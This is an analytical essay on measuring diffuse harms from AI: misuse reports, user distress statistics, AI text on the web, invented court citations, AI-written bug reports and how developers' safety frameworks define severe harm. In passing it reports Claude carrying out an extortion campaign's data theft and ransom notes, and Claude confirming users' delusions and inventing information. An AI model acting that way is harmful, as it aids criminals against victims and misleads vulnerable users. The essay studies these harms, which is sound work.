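Anthropic's first report on misuse, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (March 2025), mostly concerned small operations. Anthropic says it found them by analyzing large volumes of conversations and using classifiers. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a recruitment scam, mainly in Eastern Europe, whose operators posed as hiring managers at real companies and used Claude to make their poor English read like a native speaker's. Another group tried to get passwords for security cameras, but Anthropic found no evidence that it succeeded.

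A much more serious case followed within months. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a criminal who used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from organizations and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, and a few were higher.

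If all 17 organizations received a demand within that range, the criminal asked for between $1.3 million and $8.5 million in total. Even the higher figure is less than 1 percent of California's $1 billion threshold, so the campaign would fall below it whether counted as one incident or as 17. But ten criminals working at that pace for a year could demand about $1 billion.

These amounts are what the criminal demanded, and Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid. A victim that refused would still have had to repair its systems and deal with the people whose records the criminal had taken. The stolen data included patient information and social security numbers, which other criminals could later use for fraud. The actual cost could therefore be well below or well above the ransoms demanded.

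It is also unclear how much of this harm was due to AI. Claude chose which data to take, worked out how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic thinks that such a campaign would have been harder and slower for one person without it, which seems likely. But extortionists were doing the same thing before, so a fair estimate of AI's contribution would exclude the organizations that this criminal, or a rival, would have attacked without it.

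Anthropic banned the accounts, started building a classifier for this kind of activity, and shared technical details with partners. These measures should make similar campaigns harder to carry out.

### What the threat reports count

The later reports describe larger operations, and each one counts something different.

| Case | Period | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| Data extortion | One month in 2025 | At least 17 organizations, possibly affected |
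| Fake dating apps | Two weeks in April 2026 | At least 25,000 people who chatted with AI personas |
| Theft from a software company | Not stated | Roughly 200 of its customers, whose data the thieves took |
| Attacks by two people described as Chinese students | Not stated | Roughly 50 organizations targeted |
| Bans for malicious cyber activity | March 2025 to March 2026 | 832 accounts |

These figures can't be added together because they mix people, organizations and accounts, and some include targets who may not have been harmed. The students' case shows how few people such an operation can need. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the students used groups of AI agents, and their targets included a government agency in Southeast Asia from which they obtained citizens' records.

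The theft from the software company could count as one break-in, 200 thefts, or a separate harm to each person whose data was stolen. Anthropic suspects that the thieves belonged to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. In a similar attack on another software company, thieves took data from thousands of customer organizations. A single weakness in this kind of attack leads to many losses at once, as the failed safeguards did in the earlier phone fraud example.

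The September 2026 report also isn't a representative sample. Anthropic says that its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and aren't typical misuse. This suits a report meant to warn other companies about new methods, but it makes the report a poor guide to totals, because most aggregate harm probably comes from routine frauds. Scaling up the published cases would also be unreliable, because Anthropic doesn't say how many ordinary frauds it leaves out for each case it describes, and the published cases are probably larger than average.

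Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports on the broader sample of 832 banned accounts. Of these, 560 used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malicious software, while only 54 used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the next six.

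The increase is consistent with AI making ordinary criminals more dangerous, but Anthropic may also have got better at finding dangerous accounts. The 832 are only the banned accounts that Anthropic had enough detail to assess thoroughly, and accounts that leave a lot of evidence may be more dangerous than the rest. A risk rating also doesn't measure how much harm an account did. Some of the 832 may have stolen nothing, and one could have defrauded thousands of people.

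Matching victims' records with developers' records could fill some of these gaps. For the dating apps, the companies that processed the payments know what users spent. Anthropic passed some details to Apple and Google, whose stores carried the apps. But the studio could route payments through other companies, so calculating total losses would also require those companies' records.

Cyber-insurance claims could provide a similar check on break-ins at companies, since an insurer has to establish what each one cost before it pays. Analysts could sort the claims by size to see how much of the total came from losses far below $1 billion. They would need to match the claims with developers' records, because insurers often won't know whether the intruder used AI, and developers may know that but not the cost. Without similar matching, Anthropic's 832 bans can't be compared with the 22,364 AI-related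 complaints to the FBI, because one account may produce thousands of complaints, or none if its victims don't report.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

Some harms may arise in the conversation itself, with no criminal involved. In October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimates the percentages of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* uses that figure to convert the percentages into numbers of people.

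| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added up, because some people show more than one type of sign, and they are also easy to confuse. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, and it estimates suicidal thinking separately. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) wrongly describes the 0.07 percent as users with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation.

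A rate of 0.07 percent is only about one user in 1,400, but among 800 million users it comes to 560,000 people. This is not a count of people ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI points out that symptoms like these occur in every society, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will have many users who are ill. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 550,000 of the 560,000 would have had the same symptoms that week without ChatGPT. ChatGPT would then have caused 10,000 cases. If it had instead led some people to get help early, it could have reduced the total. OpenAI's figures are compatible with either possibility.

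The figure of 560,000 is also uncertain. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms for its system to find enough of the real cases. If the system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 560,000 people flagged each week would be false alarms. The system also misses some real cases, so the true number could be higher or lower.

We also can't get a yearly total by multiplying the weekly figure by 52, because the same people may show signs in more than one week. The total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to 29 million, if different people did each week. To find it, OpenAI would have to count the people who showed signs at least once during the year, and its published figures don't include that number.

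A more useful figure would be how often ChatGPT responds badly to someone in distress. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65 percent in conversations about severe mental health symptoms. It doesn't give the rate before the update, so the drop could have been from 10 percent to 3.5 percent or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. In a test of more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to go wrong, the updated model followed the guidelines 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the previous version. OpenAI warns that the error rates in this test don't represent ordinary use. A bad reply doesn't always do harm, and clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

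### A week of Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to assess harm more directly by examining what happened in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they used Claude models to analyze the conversations. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales.

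One scale measures "reality distortion potential", the chance that a conversation will give the user false beliefs. A severe rating means Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. In some conversations, for example, it told people that everyday events proved a conspiracy against them. Other scales cover users who hand over moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude.

Sharma and colleagues distinguish this potential from "actualized" distortion, where the user's own words suggest that the distortion happened. A user might say they ended a relationship because of a false belief, or that they regret sending a message Claude wrote.

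| Rating | Share of conversations | Number in 1.5 million | Number a day in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user adopted a false belief | 0.048% | 720 | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 | 18,000 |

Sharma and colleagues calculated the 76,000 themselves, for a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, and the other counts in the table follow from their percentages in the same way. The last column counts conversations, not people, since one person may have several in a day. The second row isn't a subset of the first, because the researchers also looked for signs of adopted beliefs in conversations rated moderate.

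Claude's rates may not apply to another chatbot, because people may use the two differently. About 40 percent of the Claude conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1 percent of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion. The rate was about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot that people use mainly for personal advice could have a much higher overall rate.

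The ratings are also less precise than the percentages make them seem. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. If there were ten moderate conversations for every severe one, and the model rated 5 percent of the moderate ones as severe, those mistakes alone would raise the severe count by half. On the other hand, the filter removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

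Signs of actual distortion are better evidence of harm. In one group of about 50 cases, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and seem to have acted on them, and some lost money or damaged their relationships. Sharma and colleagues think their rates are probably too low, because people who regret something they did on Claude's advice may never come back to say so. But nobody checked the users' accounts independently. Many users also brought the belief with them and pressed Claude to agree, so some might have done the same things without Claude's agreement. That agreement probably made matters worse for at least some of them, but we can't tell from the study how many.

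User ratings would be a poor way to find these cases. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Among conversations that users rated, the share with such potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and different people may have started giving feedback.

The study treated each conversation separately for privacy reasons, so a user who had thirty mildly misleading conversations in a month would appear in the data as thirty separate mild ratings. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the effects build up when someone repeatedly acts on false beliefs or on values that aren't their own, but they couldn't test this without following the same people over time.

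## Measuring damage to the information environment

Sharma and colleagues looked for harm to people who talk to Claude. AI-written text can also harm people who never use an AI system, by making it harder to know which documents to trust. Judges, editors, scientists and programmers depend on documents from strangers, and they can work quickly only if most of those documents are sound.

A count of people who believed something false leaves out the time spent checking for falsehoods. Suppose a court receives 1,000 briefs (written legal arguments) a year, and a clerk needs an hour to check that the cases cited in one brief exist. If lawyers never invent cases, the clerk can skip the check. If one brief in 1,000 cites an invented case, the clerk can either spend 1,000 hours checking every brief or risk letting the judge rely on the invented case. If the clerk checks them all, nobody is fooled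 and the count is zero, even though 999 of those hours went on sound briefs.

False citations damage everyone in a court by making it harder to take any citation on trust. By contrast, each non-consensual image that people made with the chatbot Grok has an identifiable victim. To measure the shared damage, some researchers estimate how much text AI now writes, and others count the bad documents that people have caught.

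### Correcting for detector error

Most estimates of how much text AI writes depend on a detector, a program that classifies text as AI-written or human-written based on its wording. Detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 articles, and a detector catches 90 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of the human ones. It would flag 135 articles, 45 of them written by humans.

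| Author | Articles | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 90 |
| A person | 900 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 135 |

The detector flags 13.5 percent of the 1,000 articles, and a third of the flags are wrong. This is a modest error in an estimate of the total, but an editor who rejected every flagged article would turn away 45 people who wrote their own work.

Researchers who know both error rates can correct the total:

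true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 13.5 percent of the texts in a collection, and it catches 90 percent of AI texts but also flags 5 percent of human ones. The corrected estimate of the AI share is (13.5 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 10 percent. This correction depends on accurate error rates. If the researchers thought the false-alarm rate was 1 percent, they would get 14 percent, and they would find about 4.5 percent AI text in a collection that contained none. Text from before ChatGPT is useful for checking the false-alarm rate, because almost everything a detector flags there is a false alarm.

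### AI text on the web

The most careful estimate for the web comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of much of the web, dated January 2019 to August 2026. They weighted the sample to represent all archived pages with at least 500 characters of text. By August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from near zero before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

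Visokay and colleagues mainly used a freely available version of Pangram, a commercial detector. They set it to flag 1 percent of human text in standard tests, but on real pages from before 2022 it flagged 4.5 percent of English pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. It also missed more than a quarter of fully AI-written English text and almost two-thirds of AI text in other languages. They corrected for both kinds of error and give a range of 22.9 to 24.4 percent. That range may be too narrow, because they measured how often the detector missed AI text using samples from older models. If newer models are harder to detect, the true share is higher.

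Pew Research Center's *how much of the internet is written with ai* (2026) used the same detector on 490,000 English-language pages from the same archive but did not correct for the detector's errors. The study's 2021 baseline appears in *Signs of AI authorship are less common in .edu and .gov domains*.

| Type of site | Pew, early 2021 | Pew, early 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
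| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 0.8% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 0.6% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Both studies find far more AI text on commercial sites than on university and government ones, but they disagree widely about the level. If Pew's detector missed only about a quarter of AI text, correcting for that would raise Pew's figure from 9.4 percent to about 12 percent, which explains little of the gap. Pew probably required stronger signs of AI than the other study did before counting a page. It flagged only about 1 percent of .com pages from before ChatGPT, and a threshold that strict would also miss many pages that AI had only edited. Tracking AI text over time requires keeping the same threshold throughout.

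New pages contain more AI text than old ones. In Pew Research Center's July 2026 snapshot, over a third of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI. But Pew notes that only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, and that these are not a random subset. Visokay and colleagues cite Graphite, which found that AI's share of new English-language articles rose sharply and then stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. Even if that share stays level, AI's share of the whole web can keep rising as long as new pages contain more AI text than existing ones.

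None of these percentages measures harm. For example, an AI-written page listing a bakery's opening hours misleads nobody if the hours are right.

### Peer reviews and scientific papers

In peer review, scientists judge each other's papers before publication. An AI-written review can look thorough even if nobody has read the paper carefully, so an editor has to do more work to judge the review's quality.

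*Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026), drawing on earlier studies, puts the AI-written share of peer reviews in 2025 at about 20 percent for ICLR, a large AI conference, and 12 percent for the journal *Nature Communications*. Both shares were near zero before 2022. The figures appear to come from *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026), whose ICLR detector was trained on 160 human-written and 160 AI-written reviews and classified all 320 correctly. Because the researchers tested the detector on its own training data, this result is weak evidence of its accuracy on new reviews. Even if it had wrongly flagged none of 160 new human-written reviews, its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 2 percent.

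*Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detectors on reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026.

| Detector | AI wrote it | AI improved a person's text | A person wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

The detectors differ almost fivefold on how many reviews AI wrote, but much less on how many involved AI at all (56 and 66 percent), so most of the gap comes from how much AI help counts as AI writing. Nobody knows how many of these reviews AI actually wrote or helped write. False alarms do happen. In *Gen-Review* (2025), a detector called Binoculars flagged six ICLR reviews from 2019 to 2022, before reviewers had easy access to AI writing tools.

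Conferences have started to act on the results of AI detectors. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that one track of the AI conference NeurIPS rejected 178 papers in 2026, 18.4 percent of submissions, for substantial use of AI. The same paper found that the detector Pangram classified about 3 percent of reviews as AI-written when AI had only polished a person's writing. The share of wrong rejections could differ from 3 percent, because the organizers rejected papers in which the detector had flagged a large part of the text. If the detector's mistakes were independent, it would almost never flag that much of a paper by chance. But the mistakes may not be independent, because an author whose style triggers the detector once could trigger it on every page.

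### Invented citations in court

Court records avoid most of the problems of detectors because a person has usually looked up the citation and failed to find it. Charlotin, a legal scholar at the Paris business school HEC, keeps a public database of decisions in cases where AI invented material, typically citations. It had more than 1,300 cases worldwide in April 2026, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*. By October, a public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), apparently the same database, listed 2,203 cases. Of these, 1,264 were from 2026, or about 140 a month.

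The database includes a few cases in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. It probably misses far more cases than that, since an invented citation enters the database only if someone notices it and a court responds. Some of the growth could therefore come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully. Nobody has counted how many filings courts checked, so we can't calculate what share of filings contain invented citations.

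Better models have not clearly solved the problem of invented citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent fall in the rate of invented citations across OpenAI's GPT models, and *Commit or Abstain?* reports that GPT-5.1 invented more than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Neither result covers the models of late 2026. Specialist legal tools that look up sources before answering have also made errors, at rates of 17 to 33 percent, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

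Someone has to check the citations in each of these cases, and a court may then have to hold a hearing and decide on a penalty. Precautions may take more time in total. Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations are not fabricated, and California's bar has proposed a duty to verify them. To illustrate with invented figures, 1,264 cases at ten hours each would take courts about 12,600 hours, while adding six minutes to each of a million filings would take lawyers 100,000 hours. Most of that time would come from lawyers who had never cited an invented case, though careful lawyers already check their citations and would lose little time.

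### Reports to open-source projects

Volunteers maintain most open-source software, which is software whose code anyone can read. Strangers send them reports of security flaws, and some projects pay for good reports. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), by March 2026 maintainers were getting a flood of AI-written reports that lacked detail or described no real error.

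The best-documented case is curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its maintainers confirmed about 15 percent of security reports as real vulnerabilities in 2024. By January 2026 the share had fallen below 5 percent, and the maintainers soon stopped paying for reports. In April, Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, wrote that the share was back to 15 or 16 percent. He wrote in a later post, *ignore the slop*, that worthless reports were "practically gone". But the number of reports kept growing, to four or five times the 2024 rate.

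At the low point, the maintainers had to check more than 20 reports to find one vulnerability. By April they had to check only six or seven, but they were receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025. If 100 reports with a 5 percent confirmation rate become 200 with a 15.5 percent rate, confirmed vulnerabilities rise from 5 to 31 and other reports from 95 to 169. More of these other reports now describe real bugs, even if they aren't security flaws. Stenberg spends almost all his working days on reports and worries about his colleagues' health. The work has also made curl safer, since the release planned for October 14 fixes 22 vulnerabilities. A measure of the maintainers' workload would therefore count some useful work as harm.

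Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products on October 1, 2026, because of a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions, as Markovic reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026) quotes Google as calling the "vast majority" of automated submissions invalid and adds that the pause will last until at least early 2027. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its payments for reports, and the Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking submissions, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. These closures also affect researchers who find real flaws. Curl recovered and Google didn't, possibly because curl had stopped paying for reports, but reporters' AI tools were improving at the same time.

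The damage looks much smaller across ordinary projects. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, studied 120,918 public bug reports from 101 popular projects between January 2024 and September 2026. They had two language models label the reports and settled disagreements by hand. The share of reports that involved AI rose from 0.7 percent in 2024 to 8.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while the total number of reports stayed fairly stable. The true share is probably higher, because they counted a report only if the discussion showed that its author had used AI or that a maintainer suspected it.

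Liu and colleagues compared these reports with others sent to the same project in the same quarter, and found no significant difference in how often maintainers confirmed the bug. But maintainers rejected 24 percent of the AI-written test programs that came with some reports, compared with 5 percent of other test programs. The study covers public reports, most of which earn no reward, so its findings may not apply to private security reports sent in the hope of one.

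### Exposure, belief and trust

A web page counts towards the volume of AI text even if nobody reads it. Visokay and colleagues therefore sorted sites by how many important sites link to them. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 11.6 percent of pages on the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and Yahoo, and on 27.5 percent of pages on the least-connected sites, such as those of small businesses. The best-connected sites have about 4 percent of the pages, but a person who clicked links at random would spend about 30 percent of their time there. By a rough calculation from these figures, 16 to 21 percent of the pages that person saw would contain AI text, compared with 24 percent of all pages.

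Readers don't choose web pages at random, so newspaper articles may be a better guide to what they see. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit by Russell and colleagues of 186,000 articles that American newspapers published in summer 2025. About 9 percent showed signs of AI, mostly in small local papers. People also read AI text outside ordinary web pages. In a February 2026 Pew survey, 60 percent of American adults said they had read AI summaries at the top of search results, though the question didn't measure how often they read them or whether the summaries were accurate.

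Exposure to false news was low before generative AI. In *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (2020), Allen and colleagues estimated that fake news made up 0.15 percent of what Americans read and watched each day. Even if AI had since increased that share tenfold, it would be only 1.5 percent, although a small group could see far more than the average.

Evidence that AI fakes have changed elections is weak. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half of the 78 uses of AI they examined, and judged that people could have made similar versions of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. This suggests that AI added little to election deception in 2024, but they did not measure effects on votes. The trials by Hackenburg and colleagues showed that AI has since become more persuasive, so the result may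 not hold for later elections.

People can lose trust in true material without believing anything false. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed about 2,000 British adults versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The video left people uncertain more often than it deceived them, and those who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi tested labels on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate, even if it was true and a person had written it. Labeling a headline as false lowered its rating about three times as much.

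These experiments are good evidence that awareness of AI can lower trust in true material. They measured reactions shortly after people saw a video or a headline, so they can't show how far AI has lowered trust across a country. Measuring that would require surveys that show the same true and false items to comparable groups every year, and some way to separate the effect of AI from the effects of politics and other causes.

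### Measures that a framework could track

Tolerance-based monitoring means tracking the rate of a continuing harm and acting when it leaves an agreed range. Setting that range requires a baseline.

| Measure | Baseline | Recent value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages with AI text | Near zero before 2022 | 24% in August 2026 | Most of it may be harmless |
| Peer reviews that AI wrote | Near zero before 2022 | 5% or 24% at ICLR 2026 | Detectors disagree |
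| Court cases with AI-invented material | Practically none before late 2022 | 1,264 from 2026, by October | No count of filings checked |
| Security reports to curl that prove real | About 15% in 2024 | 15–16% in April 2026, after a fall below 5% | One project |
| Trust in true material | No yearly series | Single experiments | Hard to attribute to AI |

The share of security reports that prove real is probably the best of these measures. Maintainers check every report anyway, so it doesn't need a detector, and at curl it fell sharply when the problem was at its worst. It would have to be paired with the number of reports, since the maintainers' workload kept growing after the share recovered. Stenberg's 2026 slides already chart the confirmed share and the hours between reports. If 50 projects published these two figures every quarter, they could agree to raise an alarm when fewer than 10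 percent of reports proved real or when volume reached twice its 2024 level. Curl would have met the first condition by January 2026 and would still meet the second.

Courts could estimate how often filings contain invented citations by checking a random sample each year. If they checked 2,000 filings and found invented citations in 10, the estimated rate would be 0.5 percent, with a likely range of about 0.2 to 0.9 percent. A sample that size would reveal a doubling or tripling of the rate but not a small change.

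Neither measure would show which developer's model was involved. Stenberg says that reporters rarely name the AI they used. But a developer can measure how often its own model invents citations by asking it legal questions before release and looking up every case it cites. *Who Checks the Citations?* has already compared several GPT models this way. If the developer also estimated how many legal documents its users draft each year, it could use the error rate to estimate roughly how many citations the model invents each year, though lawyers would catch some of them before filing.

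## What developers' safety frameworks count as severe

A developer can measure how often its model invents citations and still have no rule for responding to a bad result. Whether it has such a rule depends largely on its frontier safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, the research organization that proposed such policies in 2023, lists twelve developers that have published one. What the frameworks cover also matters outside the companies. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes them in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

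The table compares five frameworks from four large developers.

| Framework | Size of harm | One event or a total? | Fraud | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Doesn't say | No category | Removed in 2025 |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses | One event, for the stated numbers | No category | Included, but without risk levels |
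| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | The "most severe potential harms" | Doesn't say | No threshold | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | "Severe" harm and, for some risks, "significant" harm | Doesn't say | No category | Included |
| Meta, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* | "Large scale, devastating" harm | Doesn't say, but the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy | Included | No category |

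### How large a harm has to be

OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements, and uses the *Preparedness Framework* for what it considers the most serious risks. The lower of the two thresholds is for systemic risk, which OpenAI defines as a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, "including" the risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Because of the word "including," the definition could also cover severe harm that builds up over many incidents, but OpenAI doesn't say how much harm would count.

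The *Preparedness Framework* sets its threshold for severe harm at hundreds of billions of dollars and doesn't mention single incidents, so losses from many small frauds might together reach it. Gallup estimates that Americans lost $68 billion to scams in 2025, and three such years would exceed $200 billion. But most of that loss may have nothing to do with AI. If scams involving AI cost Americans $15 billion a year, and AI caused all of that loss, the total would take more than 13 years to reach $200 billion. Worldwide losses would reach it sooner. OpenAI doesn't specify the period or population over which to count losses, so its definition doesn't settle whether AI-enabled fraud is severe.

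Anthropic uses no number at all. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July, "catastrophic risk" has its plain meaning, with existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Anthropic deals with legal definitions such as California's in separate documents. The policy sets thresholds for four kinds of AI system:

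- those that help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons
- those that help well-resourced teams develop new ones
- those that could sabotage important work if they had the wrong goals
- those that automate research in fields such as AI itself

None of the four concerns fraud, manipulation or ordinary computer intrusions.

A definition without a number can include diffuse harm, since nothing in it requires a single event. Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which many AI-driven disruptions wear down institutions until they collapse, would surely count as destabilizing global systems. But outsiders can't tell how much damage short of collapse would qualify. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case similarly complained that they found no formal definition of "severe harm".

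Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two levels of severity. It is built mainly around "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that may appear in less capable models. So far these apply only to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to risks from automated AI research or misaligned models. Google DeepMind says it may add other risks later, so it could set a tracked level for cyberattacks or manipulation without calling either catastrophic.

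### Harms that build up gradually

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm is severe. There must also be a plausible way for the capability to lead to harm, and tests must be able to measure it. The harm must be "net new", meaning that people couldn't cause it with the tools available in, for example, 2021. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or have no feasible way to remedy it.

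Fraud meets more of these criteria than one might expect. It is an old crime, but OpenAI counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously achieve it at the same scale or cost. The AI tool that Heiding and colleagues tested produced personalized phishing emails at far lower cost than writing them by hand.

Fraud can also be partly measured. The British government's AI Security Institute has tested models on romance scams, CEO impersonation and identity theft. Its testers work through each crime in several steps, as a criminal would, and pose as people with different levels of technical skill. The institute says it designed these tests because reports of real fraud often omit which model the criminal used.

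The difficulty comes from combining the criterion of severity with the last one.

| | One fraud | A year of fraud in one country |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm severe? | No | Possibly |
| Is it immediate or impossible to remedy? | Often | The total builds up over months, and the country can act before it grows |

A fraud victim may lose her savings in an afternoon and never get them back, but her loss is far too small to count as severe. The yearly total of such losses may be large enough, but it builds up over months. Fraud could therefore fail OpenAI's test whether OpenAI looked at single cases or at the total, because each would meet only one of the criteria.

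Whether fraud losses count as irremediable depends on what "remedy" means. A government that notices rising losses can prevent some future frauds, but that doesn't repay existing victims. In Gallup's survey, two-thirds of people who lost money recovered none of it. A yearly total made up mostly of permanent losses could reasonably count as irremediable, though OpenAI's wording seems intended for cases such as a pandemic that nobody can stop once it has begun.

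Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, has nearly the same conditions as OpenAI's list, which OpenAI says was informed by an earlier version of Meta's framework. Meta is more explicit about what the last condition excludes. It writes that some catastrophic harms may "unfold gradually" or be partly remediable. It calls these harms serious but leaves them to other company processes instead of covering them in this framework.

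The condition makes sense if a gradual harm leaves a company time to react. But to react, the company needs a way to notice the harm and a point at which it will respond. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Meta's specifies these.

### Meta's rule on fraud

Despite this condition, Meta includes fraud. One of its three catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity is large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss to individuals or organizations" through large-scale fraud, extortion and scams. In the matching threat scenario, AI automates much of a scam operation, including choosing victims, winning their trust over time and moving the money. The AI must do this for significantly less money or time than would be possible without frontier AI.

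Meta doesn't explain how covering scams fits with its rule excluding gradual harms. It may consider a sudden increase in what scam gangs can do to be an immediate harm, or stolen money to be impossible to recover. It also has more direct experience of scams than most AI developers, because it owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

The first version of the framework, from February 2025, already included this outcome. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the original wording as "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations". "Widespread" suggests many victims, but the current version uses "significant", which could also describe one large loss. It still refers to large-scale scams, though, so I read it as covering the combined losses of many people.

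Meta's change to its standard for high risk probably matters more. Under the first version, a model had to "uniquely enable" a threat scenario to be rated high risk. It now has to "substantially contribute" to one, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. AI would almost never have met the older standard for fraud, because gangs can run every kind of scam with human workers. It could meet the newer one by making those scams much cheaper.

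If Meta finds that releasing a model could substantially contribute to the fraud scenario, it rates the model high risk and releases it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Fraud alone could therefore hold up a release, which makes Meta's framework the clearest exception among the five.

How often that would happen depends on tests that Meta describes only in outline. For attacks on computer networks, a model counts as moderate risk or lower if it solves fewer than 75 percent of simple hacking exercises in every category, with ten attempts at each exercise. For fraud, Meta says that experts will identify the biggest bottlenecks in scam operations and test whether AI could remove them. Meta will then set a threshold for each relevant capability.

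Looking for bottlenecks is a good approach, because cheaper messages don't increase fraud much if something else limits the gangs. One such limit is the senior specialist who takes over once a victim is ready to invest. A model that could do the specialist's work might increase fraud far more than one that wrote slightly better opening messages.

Meta also gives the example of AI that creates and runs tens of thousands of realistic accounts with little human help. This is fairly close to what one company has already done. The dating-app studio that Anthropic shut down in 2026 had more than 4,700 AI personas, though people at the studio still wrote the instructions and arranged the payments.

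Meta's rule doesn't require anyone to estimate a total. Any total depends on which events are counted, over what period, in what population and against what baseline. Meta specifies the events (large-scale scams) and the baseline (what criminals could do without frontier AI), but not the period, the population or how many dollars make a loss significant. Its experts judge whether a model could make large-scale fraud much easier, which they can do without knowing how much fraud there is.

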